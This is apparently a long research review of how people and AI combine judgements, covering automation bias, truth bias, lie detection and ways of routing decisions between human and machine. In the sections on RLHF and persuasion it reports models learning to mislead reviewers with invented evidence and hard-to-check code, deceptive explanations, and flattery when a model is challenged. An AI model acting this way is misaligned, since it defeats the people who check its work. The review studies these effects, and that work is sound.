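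The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they are weak evidence about recent AI systems. The average shortfall was about half a standard deviation in 2020 and 2021 and close to zero in 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues still found a shortfall in their 2026 update, so any improvement did not carry over to generative AI. They also found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Many of the experiments on lie detection used people recruited online, so professionals might do better.

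### The fake hotel reviews

The meta-analysis uses the fake hotel review experiment described earlier as an example of a loss. People with the AI's help scored 69%, and the AI alone scored 73%. These figures come from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023), and the experiment was more complicated than the example suggests.

The AI was a mock-up. Cabrera and colleagues told participants that it was 90% accurate, but arranged its answers so that each participant saw it get 22 of 30 reviews right. It was right on 1 of 5 reviews with more than three exclamation marks, 2 of 5 reviews with fewer than 50 words, and 19 of the other 20.

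One group of about 25 crowdworkers worked without the AI, and a second saw its answers. A third saw its answers too, plus a warning on short or exclamatory reviews that gave the AI's accuracy on reviews of that kind. The 69% appears to come from this third group, the only one that did reliably better than people without the AI, so it would overstate how well people do when they see only the AI's answers.

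Even the third group made little use of the information in the warnings. When there are only two possible answers, doing the opposite of an AI that is right 20% of the time gives the right answer 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and did the opposite whenever a warning appeared would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 right, or 87%. On the reviews with warnings, participants did no better than people who had no AI. They gained mainly by following the AI more often on the ordinary reviews.

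The same researchers' bird-sorting task, which the meta-analysis uses as an example of a gain from combining people and AI, also produced a clear case of automation bias. The AI was right only a fifth of the time on red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. People working alone could tell the two apart fairly well, but people who saw the AI's answers without a warning did significantly worse. The warning removed this harm, and the 90% accuracy that beat both people alone and the AI alone seems to come from the group that received it. People can therefore follow a machine too much on some items and too little on others within a single session.

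### Objections to the average

A *Nature Human Behaviour* referee, reviewing an early draft of the meta-analysis that covered only 25 papers, thought that average performance was the wrong thing to measure. The referee wrote in the journal's *Peer Review Information* that algorithms already beat people on average at tasks such as bail decisions and radiology, and that we keep people involved because we fear rare but disastrous mistakes. In software, an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a system.

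A reviewer who introduces 30 trivial errors and prevents one fatal misdiagnosis lowers accuracy, but most hospitals would want to keep that reviewer. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted this objection and added a passage recommending measures that weight errors by how serious they are. The objection shows that an accuracy figure could hide a benefit of human review, but it isn't evidence that reviewers do catch the disastrous errors, which would require counting them.

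A second referee objected to the term "weak synergy", which the draft used for any improvement on unaided humans. The referee pointed out that a strong machine gains nothing itself when it improves a weak human's performance, and that the same could be said of Google or PowerPoint. The researchers changed the term to "augmentation", as the referee suggested.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) makes a different criticism, that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Human-machine combinations with feedback did 0.12 better than the better of the two alone, while those without it did 0.17 worse.

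Neither figure is clearly different from zero. No experiment compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about those ten papers could explain the gap. The complaint is still reasonable, because people can't learn how far to trust a machine without seeing when it fails. But a series of experiments on dots shows that people can receive constant feedback and still use a machine poorly.

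### Dots, bags and faces

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, used a very simple detection task. Participants looked at a square of blue and orange dots, 52% of them in one colour on average, and decided which colour was more common. The cover story was that they were sorting mineral samples and that an automated aid was testing each sample's chemistry. The aid gave its answer first.

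Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they could disagree with it. After every image, they learned whether their answer was correct. They practiced on 50 images with the aid and 50 without, then completed 100 of each that counted.

Across three experiments with about 40 people each, participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. The aid clearly helped, but they would have been right more often if they had ignored the dots and copied its answer every time.

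Bartlett and McCarley then compared people's discrimination, d′, with what seven rules for using the aid would produce. The table's middle column gives each rule's result for a person with a d′ of 2 (84% accuracy) working with the aid, whose d′ was 3. The last column shows how far each rule's prediction was above or below participants' actual d′ across all three experiments.

| Rule for using the aid | d′ for this person | Prediction minus actual d′ |
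|---|---|---|
| Average the two parties' evidence, giving more weight to the better one | 3.6 | +1.00 |
| Average the two parties' evidence equally | 3.5 | +0.92 |
| Require less evidence for the aid's answer than against it, by the ideal amount | 3.3 | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either party does | 3.1 | +0.46 |
| Let the better party decide every case | 3.0 | +0.29 |
| In a disagreement, side with the aid 93% of the time | 2.9 | +0.11 |
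| In a disagreement, toss a coin | 2.4 | −0.27 |

The first rule is the best possible if the two parties' evidence is separate, and it gives a d′ of √(2² + 3²) = 3.6. Participants did much worse, and their d′ was closest to that of the second-worst rule, which psychologists call probability matching. This rule is like betting on heads 93% of the time because a coin lands heads 93% of the time, which wins less often than always betting on heads.

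Participants probably weren't following that rule, because they went along with the aid less readily than it predicts. Their behavior better fits a weak version of the third rule. They required less evidence to agree with the aid than to contradict it, but they shifted their criterion only about half as far as they should have. A model in which each person sides with the aid in a fixed share of disagreements fitted the data about as well, but only if that share varied from person to person between almost none and almost all. Bartlett and McCarley think that much variation is unlikely.

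In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was. Participants could have deferred to the aid when the number was high and relied on their own judgment when it was low. They seem to have ignored the number, since the aid improved their d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in those experiments and by 0.55 in the experiment that didn't show the number. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either.

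The loss also appears with more realistic images. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) had people use another aid, which was right 93% of the time, to look for knives in X-ray images of luggage. This time, performance was closest to the coin toss.

The result was similar in face matching, where people decide whether two pictures show the same person. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people had help from a facial recognition system. In all five, people with this help did worse than the system alone, and their performance was again closest to the least efficient rules.

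### Do better machines solve the problem?

People usually benefit more from a more accurate aid, but they also waste more of the help it could give. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2020) tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two more accurate aids improved people's discrimination. People used the 60% aid almost as well as possible, but fell far short of the best possible use of the other two.

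This makes sense because a very poor aid is best mostly ignored. Suppose someone is right 84% of the time alone and has separate evidence from the aid, and the aid reports how strong its evidence is. Ideal use of the 60% aid would add less than 1 percentage point to that person's accuracy, compared with about 8 points for the 85% aid and about 14 for the 96% aid. Someone who mostly ignores any aid therefore loses almost nothing with the 60% aid but a great deal with the 96% aid.

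*Leaving money on the table* (2025) found the same pattern in an experiment with 127 participants that varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. People fell furthest short of ideal performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not increase their reliance on the aid enough as it became more reliable or the task became harder.

The lie-detection experiment by Loconte and colleagues fits this account, since people were as accurate as the detector that barely beat chance but far less accurate than the better one. An organisation that buys a more accurate detector should therefore expect its reviewers' accuracy to improve by less than the detector's.

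### Deepfakes, X-rays and mammograms

In deepfake detection, Groh and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw a model's prediction were more accurate than either people or the model alone. Their paper, *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, reports two online studies in which 15,016 people watched real and manipulated videos. Ordinary viewers were about as accurate as the leading detection model of the time, but they made different kinds of mistakes. When the model was wrong, seeing its prediction often made people less accurate. In theory, a team does best when its members are equally skilled and make different errors. Few lie-detection experiments come close to these conditions, because the people in them can hardly tell lies from truths.

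Even professionals don't always benefit from AI help. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had radiologists assess X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses, although information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and treated the two as independent when they overlapped (the correlation neglect described earlier). Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists correct these mistakes, it would usually be best to have either the AI or a radiologist assess a case alone, and rarely a radiologist with AI help.

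Later evidence on doctors who use language models is also mixed. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that doctors with a model did not always outperform the model alone in studies that tested both, though they call the evidence preliminary.

Combining humans and AI has worked much better in breast screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI system marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and scored it for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that this arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with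 5.0 under standard double reading. False alarms did not increase significantly, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

A German study of 463,094 women supports the same conclusion. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when radiologists used an AI system and 5.7 when they didn't. Among other functions, the system warned radiologists when they judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists chose when to use the system, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

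Both studies are strong evidence that AI helps radiologists in real clinics, but neither had a group in which the AI decided alone, so they can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

The Swedish design also differs from the override experiments because it used AI mainly to decide how much human attention each mammogram should get. The AI could do that well even if radiologists gave too little weight to its assessment of any one image.

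### A team that beat its best machine

The clearest recent case of humans and AI together beating AI alone comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a study of trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players. Each team had up to three people and two AI agents, which it chose from a pool. On one type of question, the players first agreed on an answer by themselves, then saw each agent's answer, confidence and explanation before giving a final answer.

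| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AI agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two agents on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| At least one of the players or agents | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The 77.6% is harder to beat than the best single agent's score, because nobody could know in advance which agent would be right on each question. The teams still beat it by four points. They used almost every available correct answer, and in 5.5% of cases they found one that neither the players nor the agents had given at first.

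Several features of the tournament favoured the teams. The question writers looked for questions that were hard for people and AI in different ways, so each could often make up for the other's weaknesses. The agents used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and players might add less to a newer model. The players were also experts who took part because they enjoyed it.

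The task itself may matter more than any of these. A player who can't recall an answer may still recognise it, or check it against the clues. When players didn't know the answer, they picked out a correct suggestion 83% of the time. The agents' confidence scores were little help, since decisions based on them were right only 52% of the time. Someone reading a stranger's weekend plans has no similar way to check them, so if the detector says the plans are invented, rereading them rarely shows whether it is right.

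Even in these teams, when one agent agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other agent was right, the players stuck with the wrong answer 64.5% of the time. They may have taken the agreement as independent confirmation.

Combining human and AI answers helps less on questions that weren't written for human-AI teams. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from people and from GPT-5-mini on 1,586 questions, including three sets on detecting deception. A computer then chose between the human and AI answers based on how confident each was. No reviewer saw the AI's answer, so nobody could wrongly overrule it. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone.

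People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Choosing the better answer every time would therefore have given an accuracy of about 78%, but the AI's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong, so the computer could seldom identify which questions to give to people. Having the computer assign questions keeps reviewers from misusing the machine's verdict, as does combining independent human and machine judgements in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). But assigning questions can't improve accuracy much when people are seldom right where the machine is wrong.

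### What does truth bias add?

People also waste much of the machine's information when they judge squares of dots or X-rays of suitcases. These images contain no statements to believe, so this kind of loss can occur without truth bias. When the same loss appears in a lie-detection experiment, truth bias may be present without being the main cause.

Truth bias may instead determine which errors people make. Participants in the dot experiments had no reason to prefer either colour, and in two of the three experiments, those with the aid called about 10% of the blue images orange and about 10% of the orange images blue. They were also about equally reluctant to accept either answer from the aid. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, judges assessed statements that people had written. Those with free control missed most of the lies but accused few of the honest writers of lying.

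One simple explanation for both patterns is that reviewers rely mostly on their own judgement, so any bias in it carries over into their final verdicts. They tend to believe statements, but have no similar bias when judging dots. This would also explain how the judges in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment could reject most accusations without any special resistance to them.

These experiments differ in their participants, machines and stakes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of having a speaker. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same texts and the same machine verdicts. They would tell one group that some of the writers were lying, and the other that the texts came from two sources they had to tell apart. If truth bias affects only the direction of the errors, both groups should lose about the same amount of the machine's information, but only the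 first should favour one answer.

Underusing a machine is also unusually harmful in lie detection, because people detect lies so poorly on their own. In the dots task, participants' accuracy moved about two-thirds of the way from their own 84% to the aid's 93%, leaving them 3 points below the aid. Someone who started at 50%, as most people do with lies, and moved two-thirds of the way toward the same 93% would reach about 79%, or 14 points below the aid.

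## What changes when the statement under review comes from an AI?

In Levine's theory, people presume that a speaker has no deceptive purpose, but people disagree about whether a language model has purposes at all. Researchers who build lie detectors for language models avoid this dispute by defining a lie in terms of the model's behaviour. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts a false statement as a lie if the model demonstrably "knows" the truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a more specific test, which asks a model each question five times in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, with no incentive to lie. If the model consistently gives the correct answer, that answer is its "default belief", and a later answer that contradicts it, for instance when the model is playing a character, counts as a lie.

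By these definitions, a chatbot that always gives the wrong date for a battle isn't lying, but a reviewer still needs to catch the mistake. Anthropic points out that a model can also conceal a great deal without asserting anything false, and that a lie detector scores only assertions. Researchers can still measure truth bias toward AI answers without knowing what the machine intends, by comparing the share of answers that reviewers accept with the share that are sound.

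Some explanations of truth bias carry over to machines better than others. Levine's carries over easily, and he applies it to AI in *Automated Trust* (2026), which starts with students who used references that an AI had made up and argues that people don't consider whether information is true unless something prompts them to. Street's theory also carries over, since people whose AI tools are usually right have good reason to guess that the next answer is right too. But Bond and DePaulo's idea that people hesitate to call someone a liar hardly applies to software. If that were the main cause of truth bias, people should be more skeptical of chatbots than of human writers.

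In an experiment whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do people trust humans more than Chat GPT?* (2023), participants who knew who had written a statement were equally sceptical of human and AI writers. Participants who had to guess the author trusted statements more when they thought a human had written them, and they did less fact-checking at their own expense. However, participants rated accuracy rather than honesty, so a reluctance to accuse someone of lying may not have affected their ratings.

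In *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues found that information about generative AI made news less believable to people in general. Readers who become warier of all news will reject more true stories as well as more false ones.

### Two machines to trust or doubt

When a detector checks an AI's statement, the reviewer has two machines to consider. The table shows which way each bias pushes the reviewer.

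| Author | Detector's verdict | Truth bias | Automation bias | Algorithm aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Flag | Accept the statement | Reject it | Accept it |
| Human | Clear | Accept it | Accept it | Doubt it |
| AI | Flag | Accept it | Reject it if the trust is in the detector, accept it if it is in the author | Accept it if the distrust is of the detector, reject it if it is of the author |
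| AI | Clear | Accept it | Accept it | Doubt it |

A reviewer can believe the AI author and trust the AI detector unless the detector flags the author's statement. A general trust in machines then doesn't help the reviewer decide, and the verdict depends on which machine seems more credible. The AI author may have an advantage, because a chatbot gives reasons and replies to objections, while many detectors give only a score. Researchers could measure how much it matters that the author is a machine by showing all reviewers the same flagged answer and telling half of them that a person wrote it.

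It is hard to predict how far people will trust the detector. They might trust an AI fact-checker more because it is good at spotting the tell-tale features of fake news, or less because it seems to lack the judgement to weigh evidence (Liao, Lee and colleagues, *When an AI Says It Is False*, 2026). Trust isn't always helpful either, since an AI's fact-checks can leave people worse at telling true headlines from false ones (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2023).

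### How often do people accept wrong answers?

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their 2026 paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants worked on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

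In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

| | Correct answers |
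|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably made the same tempting mistake. The reported rates imply that participants who could consult the chatbot but didn't answered correctly about 45% of the time, much like the group that had no chatbot. Those who consulted it and received a wrong answer were correct at most 20% of the time. If they would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

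These participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers and 7.3% of the right ones. If rejecting an answer counts as flagging it, this gives a d′ of 0.62 and a criterion of 1.14. Both figures are well above those for Bond and DePaulo's judges, so the puzzle-solvers discriminated better but were much more reluctant to reject what they read.

That reluctance would be sensible with a more accurate chatbot. At these rates, rejecting answers raises accuracy only if more than about 27% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, even if everyone who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one. About half were wrong in the experiment, but participants had no warning. Participants with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not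 reliably less confident.

The effect persisted under time pressure in the second experiment, and under payment with feedback after each answer in the third. Shaw and Nave argue that cognitive surrender goes beyond automation bias because people stop deliberating altogether. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes their theory as treating AI as a third mode of human thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. The experiments show more directly that people adopt wrong answers than that they stop deliberating, because someone who thinks hard about a puzzle and is persuaded by a bad explanation would produce the same result as someone who doesn't think at all.

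### What happens to "I don't know"?

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people would decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. The five experiments, with 3,132 people, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose these questions because the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

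In the first experiment, people who could not consult the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could. In the second, which used recorded AI answers to avoid technical failures, the shares were 44% and 3%. The later experiments also tested the effect of payment. Participants in the paid groups gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and received nothing for declining.

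| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third experiment, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third experiment, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth experiment, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth experiment, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth experiment, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth experiment, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

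The AI encouraged people to guess when they would otherwise have declined to answer, but those guesses could not have lowered the share of correct answers. Some people must also have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. In the third experiment, average confidence without payment was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

Payment made people only slightly more cautious. In the fifth experiment, paid participants who were automatically shown the AI's answer lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, while those without the AI lost less than 1 cent. Participants could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

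These results show how people respond to wrong advice, but not how often AI misleads them in practice. Marcoccia and colleagues found that some more advanced models were often right about most of the films, but did not test whether people stop declining to answer to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. The results still raise a problem for one possible remedy, which is to let people answer "unsure". Street and Richardson found that this option reduced truth bias, but reviewers may rarely choose it when an AI's answer is on the screen.

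People followed these chatbots much more readily than other people followed lie detectors' accusations. One likely reason is that readers of a stranger's story already have an impression of it, while someone who can't solve a puzzle or remember a film has little to compare with the AI's answer. Readers also have to give up their initial belief to accept an accusation, whereas a chatbot's answer gives people something to believe. Having their own answer only partly protects people from deferring to the AI, since the ChatBench workers usually gave theirs up when GPT-4o disagreed.

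### Can a false explanation be more convincing than a true one?

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Valdemar Danry and colleagues found that deceptive AI explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in misinformation. They had 1,192 people rate true and false news headlines before and after seeing an AI's assessment (23,840 observations). GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations by completing phrases such as "This is false because...". In the deceptive versions, it explained why true headlines were false and false ones true. Some participants saw only a wrong label, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the explanation from that of the label.

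This experiment belongs in the human-author rows of the table because the AI judged news that someone else had written. It suggests that reviewers could agree more often with a detector that explains its flags, including when it is wrong.

Later models can also argue for either side. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version with its safeguards removed was as effective at raising belief in the theories as at lowering it. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a sound argument will feel more persuasive than an unsound one.

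Questioning the AI may not help. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants tried to expose mistakes in an AI's output. The more they objected, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery.

### Does training on human approval make errors harder to catch?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people approve of. A model could earn that approval with answers that are correct or that only sound correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared outputs from before and after this training. Thirty-five reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program.

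Training raised approval by 6 to 14 points but hardly improved correctness. To compare reviewers fairly, Wen and colleagues looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Reviewers accepted 41% of the wrong reading answers before training and 65% afterwards. In a second version of the reading experiment, which used a more general measure of approval, the rate rose from 47% to 70%. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. After training, the model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the reviewers wrote.

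Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect (an AUC of 0.993) at identifying faulty programs from a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, but hardly better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model. A detector built to find deliberate deception may therefore miss errors that mislead unintentionally.

However, the training in this experiment had serious flaws, which Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found in the code and describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site. During training, the model was given only the start of each text, and in about 87% of cases that wasn't enough to answer the question. The system that scored its answers was given none of the text, so it could reward answers for being plausible but not for being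 correct.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on one version of the reading task, this time with the full texts, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, rather than staying near chance as before. When they brought back the shortened texts but kept the other changes, accuracy fell to about chance, but the earlier pattern of reward rising as accuracy fell did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but may not fully explain why it learned to mislead.

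In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that they withheld the text from the scoring system to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The critics did not repeat the human review, so the finding that reviewers accepted more errors from this trained model still stands. But the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect, and better evidence of what can happen when the scorer cannot check the answers.

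### What happens when an AI helps people to find errors?

A human reviewer can improve on an AI critic by deleting its mistakes. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into some of the code, and the study also used code in which a contractor had already found a problem. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed code with or without CriticGPT. Those who had it started from its comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. Raters compared the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

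| | Real errors caught | Invented errors and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| Critic alone | Many more | Most |
| Contractor with critic | About as many as the critic alone | Fewer than the critic alone |

The teams kept the critic's correct findings and removed some of its false claims, but they did not find more errors than the critic did alone. The critic could also make fewer false claims by writing shorter reviews, but then it missed more real errors. For a given number of false claims, the teams' reviews were more thorough than the critic's own.

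This is very different from Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, where people also started from a machine's judgement, but their changes to it removed nearly all of its information. They had only a suspicion score, which they couldn't check. A contractor who reads that a particular line lets users open forbidden files can examine the line or run the code.

The programs in the experiment were short. By design, nearly all of those with known bugs were faulty, so the comparison doesn't show how often a team would reject a sound program. McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers that a first contractor had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a human who saw the report agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without a report, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The difference may come partly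 from the critic picking out worse answers and partly from its reports influencing the people who read them.

Later work found that AI models can be far too lenient when judging whether an output is acceptable. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested 14 models on tasks that included judging feedback on 366 Python programs by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but less than 25% of invalid ones. Rates of exactly 96% and 25% would give a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 1.2. These judges resemble the strict reader in the first section, who can tell good from bad but rarely flags anything. CriticGPT had the opposite problem, perhaps because its training rewarded it for finding faults.

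Examples can make an AI judge even more lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studied a model that judged answers to questions about videos after seeing a few sample verdicts. When most of the samples were acceptances, the model accepted 86% of answers on one dataset and 83% on another, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than human reviewers did. When most were rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of theirs.

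### Can a lie detector be truth-biased?

Language models can also be truth-biased when they judge whether people are lying. In the 2024 paper *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock collected nearly 1,000 judgements from people and language models. People judged 59% to 64% of messages honest, depending on the instructions, and models judged 67% to 99% honest. GPT-4 also failed to mention deception when nobody asked about it, much like the people in Clare and Levine's experiment.

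*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) repeated the test with eight newer models and 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, judged 59% of the reviews honest on average, compared with 71% for the others. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern. Its reasoning model R1 judged 79% honest and its ordinary model V3 only 55%, so reasoning doesn't reliably remove the bias.

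Making a model more suspicious can also reduce its accuracy. The reported rates for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the ordinary models, give these values of d′ and c:

| Instructions | Fakes caught | Genuine reviews cleared | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the writer was lying or telling the truth | 33% | 92% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| The text might be deceptive or truthful | 43% | 74% | 0.47 | 0.41 |
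| Half of the texts are deceptive | 50% | 61% | 0.28 | 0.14 |

As the instructions put more emphasis on deception, the model's lean toward "true" nearly disappeared, but it also lost most of its ability to tell fake reviews from genuine ones, and its accuracy fell from 62.5% to 55.5%. OpenAI's o3 did much better. With the second set of instructions, it identified 75% of the fakes and correctly accepted 74% of the genuine reviews, for a d′ of 1.32 and almost no lean either way. These values are imprecise because they come from only 200 reviews, and newer models may behave differently.

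The direction of the bias also depends on the material. Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, reported in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*. The model judged 71.7% of statements about people's feelings toward friends to be honest, but it leaned toward "lie" when it judged short interrogations about cheating. In one study, it correctly judged 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths (MSUToday, 2025). Those rates give a d′ of 0.21, about the same as for Bond and DePaulo's human judges, but with a strong bias toward "lie" instead of "truth". In a study with a realistic share of lies, the model's accuracy was 15.9%.

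*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that a model's truth bias varied more between datasets than between languages. When the model mistook lies for truths, it often cited an honest tone, emotion or a coherent story. Human reviewers may find the same things convincing and so tend to miss the same lies.

A lenient detector does the most harm when reviewers see only what it flags. If an AI judge flags 25% of faulty answers, even a perfect reviewer could catch no more than 25% of them. Reviewers who also see the AI answers that the detector clears have little reason to look for the errors it missed, because truth bias and automation bias both favour accepting those answers.

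## Which ways of combining judgements work best?

In most experiments so far, one person saw the machine's verdict and then made the decision. It has usually worked better to let the machine decide alone when it is confident, or to collect people's judgements before they see the machine's and combine the two by a fixed rule. Gains over the machine alone are less common. They were 1.6 and 3.6 percentage points in the two fact-checking studies below, and they disappear when people have no information of their own.

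| Design | What the person sees | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The case and the machine's verdict | The person |
| Confidence routing | Only the cases where the machine is unsure | The person on those cases, the machine on the rest |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | The case alone | The person and machine if they agree, otherwise a second person |
| Statistical weighting | The case alone | A formula |
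| One-way power | The case and the machine's verdict | The person, but only to add flags or only to clear them |

The benchmark for all of these methods is simply following the machine every time. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this already beats unaided people whenever the machine is more accurate.

### Routing by the machine's confidence

In confidence routing, the machine decides the cases where its confidence is high, and people decide the rest. The confidence threshold is hard to set because people's accuracy changes when they see the machine's output.

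Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a way to draw it without testing every possible system. They measure a single curve, V(x), which is the share of cases people get right after learning that the machine puts the chance of "true" at x. If the machine's probabilities are calibrated, its own verdict on such a case is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person should decide the case only if

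V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

Economists call V a sufficient statistic, meaning that a designer who knows it doesn't need a theory of why people respond as they do. The curve already reflects overconfidence, distrust and loss of effort, so the designer doesn't have to measure them separately. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how it is worded or which other cases the machine decides alone.

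The researchers estimated the curve in July 2024 with 1,501 American adults, who each judged 30 statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o alone (73.3%), but not on the same statements. When GPT-4o put the chance of "true" at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy its answer. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain it was true than when it gave 50%.

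The curve shows that the best policy is to let the machine decide when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and otherwise to show people that probability and let them decide. In September 2024 the researchers tested this policy and four others on new participants.

| Who decides | What people learn from GPT-4o | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, on every statement | Nothing | 68.9% |
| People, on every statement | Its probability | 72.3% |
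| People, on every statement | One of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o, on every statement | | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o when confident, people otherwise | Only the average for the statements they receive | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o when confident, people otherwise | Its probability | 74.9% |

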